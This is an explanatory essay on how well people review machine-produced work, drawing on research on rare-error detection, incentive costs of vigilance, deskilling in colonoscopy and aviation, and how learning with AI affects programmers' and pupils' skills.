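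People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. In a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people searched for targets in pictures. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later paper on the same problem. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

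Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether professionals at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, so that about 1 percent of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 percent. In the laboratory, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

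The false-alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic, where cancer was rare, and 27 percent in the laboratory, where it was common. Sensitivity works out at about 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. Some of the extra misses in the clinic therefore came from radiologists using a stricter criterion for calling an image suspicious. Some may reflect a real loss of sensitivity, but it's hard to say how much because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. The two settings also differed in ways other than prevalence. Evans and colleagues think lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists believed that the images in the clinic belonged to real patients.

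How often people catch an error may depend on how rare that kind of error is, as well as on how rare errors are overall. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92 percent of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, a translation reviewer might catch wrong verb endings, which come up every day, but miss the one sentence in a thousand where the software has dropped the word "not".

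Telling people to be more thorough seems unlikely to solve this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts that failed to remove the effect, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of a picture they had not looked at.

### Seconds per decision

All of this assumes that the reviewer is trying to find errors. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to flag claims in which the treatment did not match a diagnosis on the insurer's list. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, describing the software as a simple way to speed up payment for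 common, inexpensive procedures and pointing out that the reviews took place after treatment.

Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could have caught hardly any of the wrongful denials that can only be spotted by reading the file. It seems that they did no checking at all and that their employer was paying for their signatures.

Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires that a physician or another qualified health professional, not software, make the decision when an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. But the law sets no minimum time for that decision, so a very fast human decision could still be hard to distinguish from an automated one.

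Much smaller savings of effort can also affect reviewing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions. In many approval tools, accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason, which would also discourage reviewers from rejecting errors.

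### Why vigilance gets expensive

An employer might try to pay reviewers to be careful, but this becomes harder as the machine improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed why in 2025 with the "human-AI contracting paradox" mentioned earlier. Suppose that checking a case takes effort that the worker values at $1, and always reveals any error. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus for each error caught. If one case in 20 is wrong, the worker has to check 20 cases, on average, to earn one bonus, so the bonus must be at least $20. If one case in 1,000 is wrong, the bonus must be at least $1,000.

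With this kind of bonus, the average cost per case stays at $1, but the cost of each caught error rises from $20 to $1,000. If an error does $200 of damage, the bonus costs more than it saves once fewer than one case in 200 is wrong. Large bonuses also give workers a reason to report errors that don't exist, so someone has to verify every reported error. And a worker who dislikes risk may not want to spend weeks checking for a reward that might not come.

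The problem is worse if the employer sees only whether the finished work is correct. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses this situation. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time, a worker who accepts everything still collects a bonus for correct work in 95 percent of cases. Checking raises that to 100 percent. If checking a case takes $1 worth of effort, the bonus must be $20 to make it worthwhile, and this time the employer pays it on every case instead of one in 20. If the machine made one error in 1,000 cases, the employer would have to pay $1,000 for every case.

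Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate schemes have the same problem, whether they use spot checks or reward overall accuracy. As long as pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the machine's error rate approaches zero. They propose planting errors so that a worker's chance of finding one no longer depends on how good the machine is.

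These models assume that an employer can motivate a worker only with money, but many radiologists and editors would check carefully out of professional pride or concern for the people affected. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls professional norms insufficient on their own but offers no evidence. The models still explain why an employer can't rely on pay to keep workers vigilant. The mammography results suggest that goodwill has limits too, since the radiologists missed more cancers when they thought real patients depended on them.

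### Reviewing the output of current AI models

The older experiments mostly concern marks on images or single recommendations. Language models produce long, fluent work in which a mistake may look just like everything around it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect, where the result looked fine but was wrong. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident.

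Some people missed the defect because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed it. Others never produced evidence that would have distinguished working code from broken code, and some had that evidence but misread it. In an earlier study for the same paper, 12 users accepted plausible output without examining it closely and realised this only in retrospect, so an employer can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure.

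Sánchez describes a similar result in medicine, from a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Some received a language model's unaltered suggestions, and the others received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The course was not enough to prevent this, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

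Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured both hits and false alarms. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria before seeing an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them they had planted errors.

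The reviewers objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the AI's correct scores, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.13. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were off by two points and 55 percent of those off by four. Conditions were fairly favourable, since the reviewers had formed their own opinion first and more than a quarter of the scores they saw had been altered. However, teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the reviewers often disagreed before seeing the AI's scores, so a reviewer checking something like arithmetic might do much better.

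The narrator of a video about cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 reviewers accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge it, while the AI pointed out the error. Careful attention doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise the error.

### When reviewers do well

Reviewers do better when checking is much easier than doing the work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments on explanations, which designers often add to AI output to help people judge it. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made an answer easier to verify than to work out alone, but in other cases they could increase it. An editor can check a summary against its source if each sentence links to the passage behind it, but a fluent paragraph about why the summary is accurate mostly encourages the editor to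 stop checking.

It also helps if people decide before they see the machine's answer, according to other experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Readers in a large Swedish trial of breast screening worked this way, examining each mammogram without the AI's marks and then again with them, according to Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *Beyond AI advice* goes further and combines human and AI judgments made independently, so the machine's answer can't sway the person.

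Both methods suit work that ends in a short verdict, such as whether to recall a patient, but they are much less practical for reviewing machine drafts. A translator can't form an independent first judgment of a machine's translation without translating at least some of the text, and the employer introduced the machine to avoid paying for that.

A reviewer who knows where the machine tends to fail can concentrate on a few items. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon gives the example of a radiologist who knows which diseases an AI reads well and can delegate those and focus on the rest. Errors are then more common among the cases the radiologist examines closely, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect and reduce the effort of staying vigilant.

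The studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined suggest that feedback may help reviewers build that knowledge, but it may not be what helps people find rare targets. When Becker and colleagues mixed known targets into a search, people found more of the real ones, apparently because targets seemed more common and not because of the feedback alone. The improvement was greatest for targets that closely resembled the planted ones, so a reviewer who has learned to spot one model's typical mistakes may have to start again when the employer switches models.

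## Do experienced workers keep their skill when they only review?

An experienced editor or programmer who becomes an approver built their skill over years of producing the work. Whether that skill lasts probably depends on how much of it they use when reviewing. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviewed research on medicine, aviation and other fields, and found nothing that isolates how a change in practice affects a person's later ability to detect errors unaided. The closest evidence comes from people who stopped practising a task altogether, doctors and pilots who did part of their work with automation, and support agents and Go players who seem to have learned from AI.

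### Why reviewing may be poor practice

An editor writing a summary of an article has to decide what the story is, choose the facts that matter and find words for them, whereas an editor approving a summary only has to notice whether something is wrong with it. People can often recognise a bad opening sentence without being able to think of a better one, and correcting a wrong date exercises very little of the skill needed to write a summary.

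Psychologists who study memory make a similar distinction between recognising something and recalling it. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) cites research showing that the two abilities are in many cases unrelated. Practising one may not maintain the other. In an experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006), students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they remembered. Five minutes later, those who had reread it remembered slightly more, 81 percent against 75 percent. A week later, they remembered 42 percent, while those who had practised recalling it remembered 56 percent.

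Approving a machine's draft is closer to rereading than to recalling, unless the approver works out an answer before seeing it. But the students were learning new material, so their results don't show how quickly an expert would forget.

The other reason for doubt is that approvers usually get less feedback than pilots. A pilot who drifts off course while flying by hand sees a needle move and corrects the error. An approver who passes a faulty invoice usually gets no such signal, and if the customer complains, the complaint may go to another department weeks later. Arthur and colleagues cite earlier research that links skill loss to missing or inadequate feedback.

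### How quickly unused skills fade

Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped doing it for a while and then took a test. They measured the loss of skill in standard deviations, as in the meta-analyses of people working with AI. People tested on the day of training had lost almost nothing. After more than a year, the loss was about 1.4 according to the paper's summary, but 1.27 in its detailed results, which had only three data points for that period. With either figure, the average person would score below roughly nine in ten people who had just finished training.

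The loss did not grow steadily in between. It was 1.01 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.39 after three to six months, probably in part because different studies used different tasks. The kind of task made a considerable difference:

| Comparison | Average loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or cognitive task | Physical: 0.75 | Cognitive: 1.15 |
| Scored on speed or accuracy | Speed: 0.32 | Accuracy: 1.00 |
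| Recognition or recall test | Recognition: 0.85 | Recall: 0.96 |

Most approvers do cognitive work in which accuracy matters, and skill at that kind of work faded faster in the studies. The gap between recognition and recall was small, but none of the studies trained people on one and tested them on the other, which is roughly what happens when someone who has been approving drafts has to write one again. The small gap therefore doesn't show that it hardly matters which one a person practises. People lost about twice as much skill when they were tested under different conditions from their training, though that comparison rests on only four results.

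A much larger synthesis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without use, people lost half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. What people learn in workplace training may last better. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found an average loss of only 0.38 across 111 results, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break.

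These rates are probably too high for an experienced approver. Arthur and colleagues took 88 percent of their data from laboratory studies, in which people had typically just learned the task and then stopped doing it completely. An approver may have twenty years of practice and still reads the work every day. Many psychologists think that continuing to practice a task after first mastering it slows forgetting, although Arthur and colleagues had too little data to test this well.

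### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI weakens experienced professionals' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

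Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

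The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before their centres introduced AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres.

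The clearest fall seems to have been in the detection of less dangerous growths. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per examination as before. They found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after it. With numbers this small, a modest fall in the detection of serious growths could easily go unnoticed.

### What else could explain the fall

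Comparing one period with another can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at these centres. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed time for patients on waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

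The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which should have increased detection, because men have more adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before. However, they could adjust only for differences they had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

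Chance may also explain part of the pattern. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand, 39.7 and 29.4 percent, had the largest falls. Regression to the mean could account for this, because unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. It is a weaker explanation for the fall at all four centres, since nobody chose them for having unusually high rates that autumn.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. The same argument makes it unlikely that they forgot how to spot adenomas in that time, especially since they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. They may instead have paid less attention when the software was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and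 less focused, and cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI.

The distinction matters to an employer because inattention might disappear within days of removing the software, while a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. Sánchez seems right to treat the result as an early signal that doesn't show a lasting loss.

### Two studies that found no loss

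In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at a single centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some harm from AI.

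A Norwegian trial came closer to a direct test. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. None of these differences was statistically significant. Three of the six did better at the end than at the start, and three did worse.

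*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of cancer detection methods, calls the research on deskilling inconsistent. The Polish and Norwegian results may still be compatible. The Norwegian confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so if the Polish doctors were missing mainly tiny adenomas, a similar loss in Norway would not have shown up.

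Timing may also explain the difference. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the software much, in which case they would have had little reason to lose skill because of it. It didn't help them find more polyps, and some doctors in the trial found its sound signal disturbing.

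These doctors still handled the camera and searched the bowel in every examination, so they got far more practice than a full approver, who only accepts or rejects finished work.

### Airline pilots

Airline pilots have long worked with reliable automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

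Recognising a failed instrument is close to what an approver does. Pilots spend much of a flight monitoring instruments, but this didn't reliably prepare them to notice when one was wrong. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. This is only a correlation, from a small group with no test results from before they began using automation. Still, it suggests that people who actively supervise a machine may keep more of their skill than people who don't.

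In a larger experiment, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Their paper, *Flying the Needles* (2016), reports that recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, strayed further from the correct path.

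The two experiments disagree somewhat about hand control, which held up well in the first but seemed to have eroded in the second. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from an ideal path, so they may have picked up losses too slight to worry an examiner. They also compared different groups of pilots instead of following the same people over time, and long-haul and short-haul pilots fly different aircraft. Still, their result is a reason not to rely on seniority. If it carries over to office work, an editor with 25 years' experience who has spent the last five approving summaries could write worse summaries than a colleague with ten years' experience who still writes them every day.

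### Support agents and Go players

Not all of the evidence points to a loss of skill. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond analysed the records of 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. During chats with customers, an AI assistant suggested replies that the agents could use, change or ignore. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour on average.

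The assistant sometimes went down, which showed how agents performed without it. During these outages, agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster than they had before it was introduced. The gains were larger for agents who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. The agents had probably learned from the suggestions, because if the suggestions had merely replaced their own thinking, those who followed them most closely should have struggled most during the outages.

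The result is weaker evidence about experienced workers. Most of the benefit from the assistant went to newer and less skilled agents, who had more to learn from its suggestions, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work declined a little. Faster chats during an outage also don't prove that the answers were better. The outages were short, so agents may have remembered useful phrases that they would have forgotten after several months.

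Go offers evidence about top experts. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and programs better than any human soon became available to anyone. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) used such a program to judge 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades but improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than earlier novel moves.

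Players could have improved partly by memorising the openings the programs played most often. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues also compared professionals' moves before and after the programs became available, and found the largest improvement early in the game, where memorised moves help most. But players who copy an opening still have to play the rest of the game unaided, and the researchers found that players made fewer and smaller mistakes overall.

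### What separates these cases

An approver may have none of the advantages of Go professionals and the support agents. Go professionals train with a program and then compete without one. In training, they can choose a move, check it with the program and see at once how much it would have hurt their position. The support agents held the conversations themselves, had to decide whether each suggestion suited the customer, and often learned from the customer's next message whether it had worked.

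| | Does the person still produce the work? | How much active effort is needed? | Does the person learn about mistakes? | Unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go professionals | Yes, every move in a match | High | Yes, when they review a game with a program | Improved |
| Support agents | Partly, by choosing and editing replies | Moderate | Often, from the customer | Improved, at least in speed |
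| Experienced colonoscopy doctors | Yes, with AI marking suspected growths | High, but perhaps lower if they expect help | Rarely, if they miss a growth | Fell in Poland, with no clear loss in the other two studies |
| Long-haul pilots | Seldom by hand | Low for much of a flight | Yes, while flying by hand | Weaker than that of short-haul pilots |
| Full-time approvers | Only when they correct something | Varies | Rarely, if they approve an error | Largely unmeasured |

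The pattern fits the idea that people keep a skill if they keep producing work themselves, have to think, and find out when they are wrong. It doesn't show which of these conditions matters most, because they tend to occur together. The three conditions also don't fully explain the colonoscopy results, since doctors in different countries had different results despite doing much the same work.

The Turkish experiment with AI tutors supports the idea that effort matters, since the pupils whose exam results didn't suffer were those who got only hints and had to find the answers themselves. By the same reasoning, approvers who decide what a summary should contain before reading the machine's version could keep more of their skill than approvers with the same job title who just read it and click.

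Reviewing could also improve some parts of a skill while others fade. An editor who sees hundreds of summaries a week may learn a lot about how summaries go wrong but become slower at writing them. Researchers would have to test both error detection and writing to see both effects.

### If the machine never goes away

Losing a skill may not matter if the machine is always available. People have lost plenty of skills without regretting it, and few office workers are worse off for forgetting how to calculate a square root by hand. If software does a task reliably and nobody needs the old skill to judge the result, practising it is a waste of time.

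An approver, though, uses the skill while the machine is working. In Gan and Gan's model, human expertise adds information to what an automated checker finds, so an organisation whose people are less skilled misses more errors even when the checker is running normally. An approver who has forgotten how to structure a summary may still notice a wrong name but miss that the summary leaves out the article's main point.

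The Polish doctors may be an example. Before the AI software arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations. After it arrived, they found them in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI and 22.4 percent without it. A hospital that compared only the two later figures would conclude that the software was helping. The fall from 28.4 to 25.3 percent was not statistically significant, and all the rival explanations for the Polish results apply to it as well. If the fall is real, the AI did not fully make up for what the doctors had lost.

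If the comparison with the earlier period is sound, it also affects how to read the many randomised trials in which doctors detected more adenomas with AI than without it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that some of this advantage may have arisen because the doctors in those trials had become worse at detecting adenomas without AI.

The case for letting workers' skill decline grows stronger as the machine improves. Gan and Gan show that, under fairly broad conditions, the better the checker, the fewer additional errors an extra unit of human skill would catch. An employer who wants only to minimise costs may then have good reason to spend less on maintaining skill. If approvers no longer catch anything the machine misses, their skill doesn't help catch errors while the machine is working.

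An employer can easily mistake a decline in the approver's skill for an improvement in the software. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 summaries contain an error and an editor catches 60 percent of those errors, making 30 corrections. If the editor's skill fades until they catch only 30 percent, they will make 15 corrections. They would also make 15 if they were as good as ever and the software made half as many errors. The employer would need an independent check of the summaries to tell which had happened.

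## Can people learn to review work they have never done themselves?

Experienced doctors and pilots learned their skills before automation could erode them. Software companies have moved their staff towards approving machine-written work faster than most other employers have, so someone who becomes a programmer in 2026 may never write much code unaided. If people must write code to learn to judge it, competent reviewers will become scarcer as today's senior programmers retire.

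### How much code machines write

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated three-quarters of the company's new code. That figure covers only Google, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the industry-wide share is unmeasured. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because Sonar's definition is looser than Google's.

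Newer figures come from GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. Programmers there usually propose a change through a pull request, which someone has to accept before the change joins the main code. AI agents opened 110 million pull requests in September 2026, over 40 percent of the total, up from 17 percent in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). The count includes proposals that nobody accepted, and GitHub also hosts many hobby projects in which the owner is the only reviewer.

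### How closely people read it

The best evidence on reviewing comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with firms that hadn't yet adopted them. After firms introduced coding agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' output of software did not rise to match, because the extra code had to wait for review.

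These reviewers don't seem to have been signing off on code with little scrutiny, as Cigna's doctors apparently did with insurance claims. But longer reviews and more comments could also mean that the code was worse, and neither measure shows the reviewers' hit rate.

Programmers have doubts about how well they understand the code they approve. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev, in which only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Forty-five percent said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47 percent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if people believe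 human reviewers can't keep up, though Chen and Stratton's data also point to a bottleneck.

Reviewers may also have more to decide than before. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Gill argues that "review is the only gate left" now that almost anyone can turn an idea into code. A reviewer would then have to judge whether a feature should exist as well as whether it works.

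### Learning a new library with AI

Most of these reviewers learned to program before AI could do it for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied what happens when people learn with AI. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. None of the programmers had used Trio before, though more than half had at least seven years' programming experience.

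Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct code for both tasks. All participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, explain what pieces of code did and answer questions about Trio's concepts. Shen and Tamkin tested these abilities because people need them to supervise AI-written code.

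The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the difference is fairly large, at about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance.

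The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. But if it holds up, people who learn with AI fall furthest behind at finding errors, the skill an approver needs most.

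Some people learned well with the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
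| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people in the last three rows did about as well as those who had no AI. The two who scored highest let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, which makes them the most interesting for approver jobs. Before they began asking questions, they looked much like the people in the first row, who scored less than half as much.

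Two people are far too few to base a training scheme on. Participants also chose how they worked, so more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. To test whether the questions help, researchers would have to assign some people to ask them. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure whether the gap would last after months of using Trio.

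The earlier trial runs showed that it can be hard to keep people practising without AI. In the first, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin eventually switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

### Answers or hints

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the Turkish school experiment mentioned earlier, which had nearly a thousand pupils. During practice, pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than classmates without AI, and pupils with the hints-only version scored 127 percent higher. In the unaided exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had practised without AI, while the hints-only group scored about the same as them.

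Even the hints, which greatly improved practice scores, did not measurably improve exam scores. An employer who judges trainees by the work they produce with AI could overestimate how much they have learned, like a teacher who looked only at the practice scores.

Trattner concludes that the results depended on who did the thinking, not on the tutor's accuracy. That may be right, but the two versions also differed in accuracy. Teachers had supplied the hints-only version with correct solutions and common mistakes, whereas the ordinary chatbot got about half of the problems wrong. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the benefit of hints from that of a better-informed tutor. It also tested pupils on solving problems rather than checking answers, and someone who can't solve an equation may still be able to check a proposed answer by substituting it back in.

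Outside experiments, the effect of AI on learning is much harder to isolate. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compared students' scores on assignments that allowed AI with their scores on supervised exams that did not. The assignment scores were much higher, but assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and how much is at stake. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people develop elite skills, found that newer cohorts practised in a style consistent with using AI. Neither differences in existing skill nor established users taking up AI explained the change, but the paper does not establish that AI caused it.

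### Fewer jobs for beginners

People can't learn on the job, with or without AI, if nobody hires them. Using American payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 16 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) also cites a 25 percent fall in new graduates hired by the largest technology companies between 2023 and 2024.

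The 16 percent fall is relative to employment of young workers in the least exposed occupations, so it isn't necessarily the share of jobs that disappeared. If employment of young workers in those occupations had grown by 5 percent, for instance, a relative fall of 16 percent would mean that it fell by about 12 percent in the most exposed ones.

There are several rival explanations. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and then interest rates rose sharply in 2022. A change in US tax law that year made programmers more expensive to employ. Employers in financial difficulty often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts beginners most. Programming job advertisements had started to fall before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the models available in 2023 could do little programming without help.

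Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, so a shock that hit all of a firm's young workers equally can't explain their result. The pattern remained when they left out technology companies, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. These findings make AI a plausible cause of at least part of the fall. But a firm with less money might have cut junior programmers before other junior staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

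Data from 2026 haven't settled the question. *Labor market impacts of AI*, which Anthropic published in March, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but it did find tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Chen and Stratton found that employment and software output both changed less than the productivity gains would suggest. But total employment can change little even while firms shift from junior to senior staff.

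At least one employer, Anthropic, says AI has changed whom it hires. Its co-founder Jack Clark said it was recruiting more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Returns on intuition*. Senior researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Anthropic's model Claude now does much of that work. Anthropic was growing quickly, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the change in hiring.

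### Are today's juniors tomorrow's reviewers?

Many people in the industry worry that firms are relying on experienced reviewers without training replacements. Junior programmers have traditionally learned to judge other people's work by spending years writing simple code and making mistakes. If firms stop hiring them, there will be too few competent reviewers a decade later. Cao adds that a shortage would make each check more expensive, so firms would check less even where they now check carefully.

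The argument assumes that people learn to review work by doing it themselves, that no other training can replace this, and that firms won't pay to train people whose work they don't need. It also assumes that firms will still need human reviewers when today's beginners become experts.

Reviewing work doesn't always require experience of producing it. Many good book editors have never written a novel, and football referees don't need to have played professionally. Reviewing can also improve a person's own work. Kristi Lundstrom and Wendy Baker (2009) compared two groups of students learning to write in English as a second language. One group only commented on other students' drafts, and the other only used comments to revise drafts. Over a semester, the students who gave comments improved their own writing more.

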